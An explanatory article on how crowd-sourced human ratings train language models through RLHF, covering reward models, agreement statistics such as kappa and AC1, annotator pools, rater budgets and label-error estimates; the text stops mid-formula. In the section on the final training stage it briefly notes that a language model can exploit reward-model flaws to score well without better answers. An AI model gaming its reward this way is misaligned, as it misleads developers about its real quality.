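# The quality and reliability of crowd-sourced human feedback for language models

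## How people's ratings become a training signal

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns from huge collections of existing text. It can then continue a passage well, but it answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had received no further training. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about governors and executive orders and fragments of web pages. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it further on human judgements of what a good answer looks like, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

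Crowd-sourced human feedback consists of judgements from large numbers of people, paid or unpaid, who mostly work separately from each other and from the researchers who use the results. Researchers call these people annotators, or raters if they judge but do not write. Annotators often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. This disagreement might come from error, from real differences between people, or from an annotator having no settled preference to report. The usual training data does not distinguish between these possibilities because of the arithmetic the method uses.

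### What annotators do

The most laborious task is writing a model answer from scratch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first dataset for InstructGPT held about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types) with answers written by annotators. Judging answers is quicker than writing them, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is something like tone or politeness, which has no single correct form.

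Annotators judge answers in several formats. They may score one answer from 1 to 5, or rank several answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI's annotators did; a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. Most often, they compare two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales include a tie in the middle, while others, such as the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, have an even number of steps, so the annotator has to favor one answer. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce even finer scales to a binary choice before training. The preference data (the stored comparisons and scores) then contains identical records for an annotator who strongly preferred an answer and one who barely preferred it.

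### From one comparison to a trained model

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on answers from many models. Somebody asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The comparison enters training as a triple: the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The triple doesn't record the annotator's reason, which may have been the correct name, the advice to check, or just the fuller reply.

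The triple goes first to a reward model, a second model whose only job is to give any answer a number for how much people would like it. To build one, developers usually take a language model, strip off the layer that predicts words and put in its place a small layer that produces a single number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a human choice, and nearly all of them use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the Bradley–Terry model gives

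P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

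Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each triple, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's choice. Suppose the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers start with equal scores. The penalty is then −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and the training step raises the Ramaphosa score and lowers the Zuma score. Once the Ramaphosa score is 1 higher, the penalty is 0.31. The adjustments also get smaller, because their size is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the rejected answer, which has fallen from 50% to 27%. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns features that preferred answers tend to share, and it can score answers that no person has read.

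The last stage needs no human labels. In the InstructGPT project it used about 31,000 further prompts. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization in InstructGPT) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model can exploit flaws in the reward model by finding answers that score well without being any better. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula.

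Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### What a 73% majority can mean

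Suppose that 100 people each compare answers A and B once, and 73 choose A. The score gap that fits these votes best is the one that gives A a 73% chance. Solving the formula for the gap yields

*a* − *b* = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99

or about 1. Now consider who might have cast the votes. Perhaps everyone wavers, and any of the 100 would pick A with a probability of 73% on any given day. Or perhaps the population is divided: 73 people always choose A, 27 always choose B, and nobody wavers at all. The expected vote is the same, and so is the fitted gap. In the wavering population a gap of 1 describes each person accurately. In the divided population it describes nobody, since every individual has an overwhelming preference in one direction or the other.

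Hidden ties can also produce a split vote. Suppose 46 out of 100 people firmly prefer A, the other 54 see no difference, and the form doesn't let them choose a tie. If those 54 split evenly, A gets 46 + 27 = 73 votes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) concludes more generally that anonymous choices between two answers identify only the overall balance of preference, not whether a split comes from lasting differences between people, hidden ties, or both. A developer who wants to remove minority votes as noise, or to build different models for different users, needs evidence from another source to justify it.

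One way to get such evidence is to ask the same people again. If their first answer doesn't influence their second, the wavering population will repeat its first choice about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), the partly indifferent one 73% of the time, and the divided one always. The test is unreliable if people remember their first answers, and few large datasets allow it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that a January 2024 dataset from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous models, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average.

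The ambiguity can change which answer should win. Suppose 73% of users mildly prefer A, with a personal score gap of 1, and 27% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4. One vote from each user gives A about 54%, so a single Bradley–Terry model ranks A higher. Yet the average gap across users is 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4, or −0.35, which favours B. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task can recover the ranking by average benefit, and that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the contest gets closer. Their proof assumes each repeat is independent, which is optimistic about people. Another approach is to ask users for more than pairwise choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

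### Reliability and validity

Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement, with the same or different annotators, gives the same result. Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what people take it to measure. Ten annotators might all choose a long, well-formatted answer that gets a medicine's dose wrong over a short, correct one, and make the same choice a week later. Their ratings would be perfectly reliable. They might also be a valid measure of what readers like at a glance, but not of medical accuracy. The example is plausible, since Lambert lists length, formatting and agreement with the user's own beliefs among the known biases in preference data.

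Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure only reliability. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert and crowd annotators on the preference dataset MultiPref. On 2,885 items, the experts all agreed with one another, and so did the crowd workers. Yet the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of those items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. When only a few people judge each item, some unanimity arises by chance, so the 9.2% probably overstates the number of lasting disagreements between the groups. Still, when two unanimous groups contradict each other, at least one group's labels are a poor guide to what the other was judging, and measuring agreement within each group can't reveal this.

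### Who the annotators are

So it matters who is in the annotator pool, which is everyone whose judgements enter a dataset, along with how much of the work each person does. Laboratory staff label some of the data; they know what the developers want and usually want it too. Contractors follow written instructions, often for months. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test, while other developers buy the work through specialised vendors. Lambert describes a typical small contract as about $500,000 of comparisons, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, with the buyer expecting to discard much of the early data.

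Platform workers have a looser tie to the project. They sign up to an online marketplace and take short tasks from many customers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are, used 2,296 annotators, whom its researchers screened through the marketplace Prolific. Volunteers contribute to public projects such as OpenAssistant and Aya. Ordinary users give feedback when they click a thumbs-up, pick one of two replies in a chat window, or vote on Arena, though they may never think of themselves as annotators. They bring their own questions, and nobody tells them what a good answer is. According to Lambert, it is still an open question whether paid workers with long instructions report the customer's preferences or their own.

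The marketplace model came to AI through Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to IEEE Spectrum, the service grew out of an internal Amazon system for farming out small jobs that were easy for people and hard for computers, and Jeff Bezos decided to sell the system to other companies. It opened in 2005 and is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Similarly, according to ACM Queue, programmers' software could send out a request and get back a result as if it had called another program, when a person had done the work.

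Businesses and researchers used Mechanical Turk to caption images and transcribe audio, and later to moderate content and produce training data. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people signed up. Kauffman, who did this work full-time for a living, calls it typically underpaid.

Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that Mechanical Turk "permanently closed on September 30, 2026". The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that customers used for labelling data and for human review. Amazon gave no reason beyond a routine assessment of its products. Even before the closure, customers who paid for human judgement could not be sure of getting it. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study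 in which up to 46% of the platform's workers used AI to complete their tasks.

The work had been moving away from Amazon's MTurk for years. In the In These Times opinion piece *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, Krista Pawloski names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the companies that took its market share. Pawloski began tagging photographs on MTurk in 2008 and later helped to lead a workers' organisation. This is a participant's account and includes no market figures.

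### Where human ratings still count in late 2026

Much of the scoring no longer involves a person. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. For much of the rest, they use AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade or compare answers. Price is a large part of the appeal. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

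Models now write most of the example answers that annotators once wrote, except on the hardest problems. It is less clear whether they can replace people as a source of preference data. Academic studies find that AI judgements do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage and publish little that would show outsiders why. Developers also still need people to establish the correct answers in the tests they use to measure both models and AI judges.

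Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. The claim about human data seems to conflict with the list of human biases in Lambert's book, and it depends on which humans provide the data. The question of which humans also applies to AI judges. *Whose Gold?* tested three models as judges, and where experts and crowd workers differed, all three agreed more with the crowd workers.

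## How agreement between annotators is calculated, and how much they agree

Suppose that two annotators label the same 100 model answers "good" or "bad" and choose the same label for 82 of them. Their raw agreement is 82%. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because two people who labelled the answers without reading them would also match on some. Statisticians have devised several corrections for these chance matches. Depending on how often the annotators said "good", the same 82 matches can give a score of 0 on Cohen's kappa and 0.78 on another common measure, Gwet's AC1.

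### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 all take the form

(*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *P* is raw agreement and *C* is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1, agreement no better than chance scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The measures differ in how they estimate *C*.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same items. *C* is the rate at which they would match if each kept their usual mix of labels but handed the labels out at random:

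*C* = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of items to which the two annotators give label *k*, and Σ means the sum over all labels. If both annotators say "good" half the time, *C* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, so that a gap between 1 and 5 counts for more than a gap between 4 and 5. With the usual quadratic weights, the formula is

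weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap between the two annotators' scores) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more ratings per item. Every item needs the same number of ratings, though they can come from different people. Here *P* is the share of matching pairs among an item's ratings, averaged over all items. An answer that two annotators call good and one calls bad contributes 1/3, because one of its three pairs matches. The chance term is *C* = Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is label *k*'s share of all the ratings. With two annotators, the result is usually close to Cohen's. If the same annotator had said "good" in all 18 disagreements in the example, for a total of 59 "good" ratings against the other's 41, Cohen's kappa would be 0.65 and Fleiss' 0.64.

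Krippendorff's alpha suits the untidy data that crowd work tends to produce, with any number of annotators and gaps wherever somebody skipped an item. It is a ratio of disagreements:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, with each item weighted by its number of ratings. *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the dataset, regardless of item. An item with only one rating is excluded because it has no pair, and an item with three of its five planned ratings has a weight of three. The researcher chooses a distance that suits the labels. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 otherwise. For scores, it is the squared difference, so 4 and 5 are 1 apart, while 1 and 5 are 16 apart. For ranks, it depends on how many of the dataset's ratings lie between the two. In the example, where both annotators say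 "good" half the time, alpha is again 0.64.

Researchers choose a measure partly out of habit. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used weighted Cohen's kappa because its 1,000 annotators rarely rated the same sets of items. Krippendorff's alpha also works in that situation, and with squared distances it gives nearly the same number.

### When nearly every answer is good

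Suppose two annotators rate the same 100 answers, and each labels 90 of them "good". They agree that 81 answers are good and 1 is bad, and they split on the other 18, so their raw agreement is 0.82. The agreement that Cohen's kappa expects by chance is also 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is 0. Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

| Measure | Both say "good" 50% of the time | Both say "good" 90% of the time |
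|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this result. Gwet's reasoning is that people don't guess on every item. They guess on the hard ones, so only matches on those can be luck. Nobody can observe which items an annotator guessed on, and AC1 therefore rests on an estimate from the labels themselves:

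*C* = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / (*q* − 1)

where *q* is the number of possible labels. This estimate is highest when annotators use all the labels equally, and it falls to zero when they use only one. For the 90% example it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which amounts to assuming that annotators guessed on 36% of the items and matched by luck on half of those. AC1 is then (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.78. AC2 is the version for scales. It gives partial credit for near misses, from 1 for identical scores down to 0 for opposite ends of the scale. Its chance term is the one above multiplied by *T* / *q*, where *T* is the sum of the credits over all *q* × *q* pairs of scores. If only identical scores earn credit, *T* equals *q* and AC2 is the same as AC1.

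The best argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall sharply even when the annotators are just as accurate as before. For example, suppose two annotators each label an answer correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers in a batch are good, they will agree on about 82% of them and have a kappa of 0.64. If all the answers are good, they will still agree on about 82%, but kappa will be 0 because two annotators who each say "good" 90% of the time would be expected to agree that often by chance.

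Defenders of kappa can point to the same table of labels. Each annotator marked 10 answers as bad, and they agreed on only one, the overlap expected if each had picked 10 answers at random. The labels are therefore no help in finding bad answers. Two people who labeled 90% of answers "good" at random, without reading them, would be expected to produce the same table, which has an AC1 of 0.78.

Both arguments are right, because careful annotators rating a uniformly good batch produce the same data as annotators who press buttons without reading, whatever the batch. Reporting agreement separately for each label at least makes the problem visible. Here, agreement is 90% for "good" (2 × 81 / 180) and 10% for "bad" (2 × 1 / 20).

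Researchers tend to choose Gwet's measures when some labels are much more common than others. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for yes-or-no judgements of text that a model had written about images. The annotators accepted the wording of every Spanish caption, so AC1 is 1.00, but kappa is undefined because *P* and *C* are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses AC2 rather than alpha for similar reasons. Three annotators scored each of 240 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and AC2 ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, depending on which quality they were judging.

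### Agreement in the founding studies

Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the paradox. If developers randomize which answer appears as A, annotators choose A and B about equally often, however good the answers are. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and each of the corrected measures is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement rate.

OpenAI's earliest study in this line of research, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had annotators pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with the annotators 38% of the time when the texts were meant to have a particular sentiment, and 46% for summaries. Random guessing would have given 25%.

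For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's annotators compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. When the summaries came from one baseline model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error (2 and 4 points) overlap, and the 77% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had kept only annotators who reached a minimum level of agreement with them. Across the training data, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. All these figures are higher because they exclude comparisons in which someone had no preference. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest.

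For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The test mainly concerned sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, which may explain why the screened annotators did not agree more often.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, which the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's figures. They selected workers for writing well and holding interesting conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. They expected the quality of the work had improved as the project went on.

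The last column of this table applies the chance correction to the published rates, assuming no ties.

| Study | Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sentiment | Researchers with annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| The same study, summaries | Researchers with annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
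| The same study | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training annotators with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| The same study | Unscreened annotators with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

Agreement of 46% among four options and 63% among two turn out to be about equally good.

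These rates are not necessarily a ceiling on how well a reward model can predict human choices, though people sometimes treat them as one. The best possible model would always predict the majority choice, and it could be right more often than a typical annotator. If every comparison split people 84 to 16, two annotators would agree about 73% of the time, and the best model would be right 84% of the time. If people were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, two annotators would again agree about 73% of the time, but the best model would be right no more often than that. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their training annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. That agreement rate isn't enough to tell whether the models were at their limit or more than ten points below it.

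The wording of the question also affects agreement. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

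### Why newer figures are hard to compare

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, reports a much higher weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, and about the same for the general, science and programming portions separately. Three to five annotators rated each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers then kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded any comparison where those three differed by more than 2 points.

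Keeping only the closest ratings produces agreement even when the ratings are random. If five people label each answer good or bad by tossing a coin, at least three labels must match, so keeping the three closest gives perfect agreement on every item. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, and NVIDIA's annotators were not rating at random. The researchers also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the result. Still, 0.890 measures consistency only among the ratings that were kept. That is useful to know when training on them, but it doesn't estimate how closely two newly hired annotators would agree.

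Agreement is far lower in related data before such filtering. In *HelpSteer2*, the kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several quality steps that included the same keep-three rule. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for preferences derived from the scores of HelpSteer2's individual annotators, and 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair.

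Weighted kappa also depends on the spread of the ratings, because the gap expected by chance is larger when annotators use the ends of the scale. The general portion of HelpSteer3 has a higher kappa than HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier NVIDIA set of preferences (0.896 against 0.878). But the published spreads imply that two annotators typically differed by slightly more in the newer data, about 0.93 points compared with 0.85 in the older.

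Other recent studies compare annotators in different ways. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers from Prolific judged 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320, but this was a leave-one-out comparison between each person's rating and the average of the others, which is steadier than any one person's rating. *HREF* (2024) used another leave-one-out measure, and its four annotators per pair agreed 67.0% of the time. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, two annotators classified 90 items with a kappa of only 0.17. One was a non-expert and the other was a professional team, so the figure reflects both the difficulty of the task and their different backgrounds.

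### Adding annotators to each item

Individual ratings can be unreliable while their average is fairly stable. The standard estimate is the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *K* ratings has reliability

*R* = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

*R* is the expected correlation between this average and the average from a new panel of the same size. Weighted kappa is a reasonable substitute for *r*. With MultiPref's 0.268 as *r*, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.59 for four ratings, 0.79 for ten and 0.88 for twenty, so each extra annotator improves reliability less than the one before.

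Real gains from majority voting can be smaller than the formula predicts, because it assumes that annotators err independently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on a subset with several labels per comparison, and the majority of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If three annotators erred independently and each matched a fixed answer 72% of the time, their majority would match it 81% of the time. The annotators probably made errors on the same comparisons, and the researchers' own choices also varied.

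Every additional rating costs money that could have gone on another item. The trade-off is simplest when the goal is one average, such as a model's mean score. With *N* items and *K* independent ratings of each, the variance of that average is

(variance between items) / *N* + (variance between ratings of an item) / (*N* × *K*)

A fixed budget sets *N* × *K*, and therefore the right-hand term. The left-hand term shrinks as *N* grows, so one rating per item is best. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found a similar result when it paid crowdworkers to check explanations of what individual parts of a neural network respond to. For most budgets, error was lowest with one or two raters per input, and the study settled on two raters and 90 inputs. OpenAI's summary project usually collected a single label per comparison for its training data, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

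Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology argue in *Forest vs Tree* (2025) that tests of models often need the opposite. They simulated comparisons between two models. Model A's labels followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's had some random noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed for a significance test to show that A was better.

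The number of ratings needed, and how best to divide them among conversations, depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy counts how often a model's most common label matches the humans' most common label. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, with the noise share at 30%, accuracy required 1,000 ratings, one per conversation. Total variation compares the whole split of labels, so a model that splits 90–10 loses points if the humans split 60–40. It required only 500 ratings, with 80 people rating each conversation.

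Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing the work for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The case for many raters is sound when the goal is to measure how opinion is split. But 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations, too few to check a chatbot's safety. The simulation draws all its items from one distribution, so it has no rare topics that a small sample could miss. The recommended number of raters also depends on the statistical goal. In the same simulations, seven raters per conversation gave the narrowest confidence interval for total variation.

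A follow-up study suggests that the budget is too low. The earlier simulations treated every rating as independent, but most annotators rate many items, and their personal habits carry over from one to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. On a set of toxic comments, accounting for the batches in which people worked raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, still with one per comment. On the safety conversations, accuracy required 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation. The advice to use few raters for accuracy therefore held for the toxic comments but not for the safety conversations.

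The total number of annotators also matters, regardless of how many label each item. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that with a fixed set of raters, some error remains no matter how many examples each rater labels. For example, if ten people label 1,000 answers each, the data will give a precise picture of those ten people, but not necessarily of anyone else.

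### What high and low agreement can hide

Agreement doesn't establish validity. The expert and crowd panels described earlier were each unanimous but contradicted each other, and AI judges are another example. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed 77% to 80% of the time. Six language models judging such pairs agreed with each other 90% to 96% of the time and with the students 74% to 90% of the time. The models predicted the students' choices fairly well but agreed more with each other, probably because they had learned from similar text. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* found the same pattern in a harder task, where every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a human.

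People can also reach agreement by talking. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of summary comparisons after discussing them. Discussion may have cleared up misreadings, or one researcher may have adopted another's taste. Shared instructions can have a similar effect on hired annotators. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them.

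Low agreement is weak evidence that annotators were careless. Researchers who designed the summary task had every reason to take care, but they still disagreed on about a third of the hardest comparisons. Sometimes the disagreement comes from how the labels are defined. After the astronomy pilot produced a kappa of 0.17, the researchers concluded that they needed fewer categories, with criteria that annotators could check.

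Sometimes the answers are close in quality, or good in different ways. The summary project's researchers picked out one hard case, a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother to help. One summary wrongly said that the writer doubted whether to try on dresses at all, while the other was accurate but missed the gist of the post. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Their instructions gave more weight to the gist than to accuracy, but set no firm rules for trading one against the other.

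## The view that disagreement is mostly error to be reduced

The two wedding-dress summaries were close, but some labels look like plain mistakes. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reprints several comparisons from HH-RLHF, the preference dataset Anthropic built for its early assistant. One user asked what it means to be antisocial. The preferred answer is an apology for not understanding the question, and the rejected one is a clear definition. Another user had just bought a first cat and asked what it would need. The preferred answer is "What do you want to know?", while the rejected one starts with warmth, food and safety. It is hard to think of a taste or moral outlook that would favour these choices. The annotators probably misread the screen, clicked the wrong button or had stopped paying attention.

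Developers who treat disagreement as noise argue that most comparisons have a better answer, and that annotators miss it because they are tired, rushed or unsure what the question means. Discussion brought OpenAI's researchers close to full agreement on summaries, and narrower questions raised agreement among the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF*. A short conversation or a clearer question should have had less effect if the disagreement came from settled differences in taste.

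Estimates of the error rate vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which draws on votes by Reddit users. The last figure can't be an ordinary error rate, since a two-way label that was wrong 48% of the time would carry almost no information. The paper lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that each answer was judged separately as good or bad. If so, a poor answer that was correctly preferred to a worse one would look like a labeling error.

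Zhang and colleagues cite a more common estimate, that 20% to 40% of comparisons in open datasets may be wrong. Some of these figures seem to be disagreement rates rather than error rates. The range for OpenAI's Reddit summaries is 21% to 27%, and OpenAI's researchers disagreed 27% of the time. But the two rates differ, because two people disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a disagreement rate of 27% implies an error rate of only 16%.

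### Guidelines, screening and test questions

The easiest way to reduce disagreement is to ask annotators more specific questions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, defined ten yes-or-no errors for annotators to check for, such as whether an answer repeats itself, contradicts itself or breaks a length limit in the prompt. Good written guidelines also include examples and state which aim takes priority when two conflict.

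Developers then choose who gives the feedback. Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific whose earlier customers had approved all their work. Other developers set a qualification test, though this improves feedback only in the skills the test measures. OpenAI's screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other slightly less often than an unscreened group did.

Once the work starts, developers mix in questions with known answers. Hosking and colleagues took answers that a model had written for one prompt and showed them under a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced answer below its rival more than 97% of the time. A handful of such checks separates careful annotators from careless ones. Someone clicking at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, while someone who gets each one right 97% of the time has about a 97%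 chance. But the checks work because they are easy, so they don't test whether an annotator can spot a wrong drug dose, and a worker who pastes the question into a chatbot will pass them too.

### Voting

Even careful people slip, so developers often collect several labels for the same item and keep the most common one. Suppose that one answer really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

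*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With five annotators, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are. The probability of that is 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or about 84%.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
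| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

When each annotator is right 70% of the time, going from one label to three triples the cost and raises the majority's accuracy by eight points. Two more labels add another five points. In the bottom row, most annotators are wrong, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Some projects accept labels without majority agreement. For *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), six experts graded role-play dialogues as good, normal or bad, and the researchers kept a grade if at least two experts agreed on it. With three possible grades, at least two of any four experts must agree, so the rule can exclude a dialogue only if fewer than four experts grade it.

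### The Dawid–Skene method

A simple vote counts everyone equally. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates and the true labels together, with doctors' conflicting records of the same patients as their example. It runs as follows:

1. Guess the true label of every item by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator with those guesses, and record how often they give each label when the guess is "good" and when it is "bad".
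3. Use these records to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If the annotators' errors are independent, then

P(the true label is *t*, given the votes) ∝ *s*ₜ × Π *e*ₖ(*t*, *v*ₖ)

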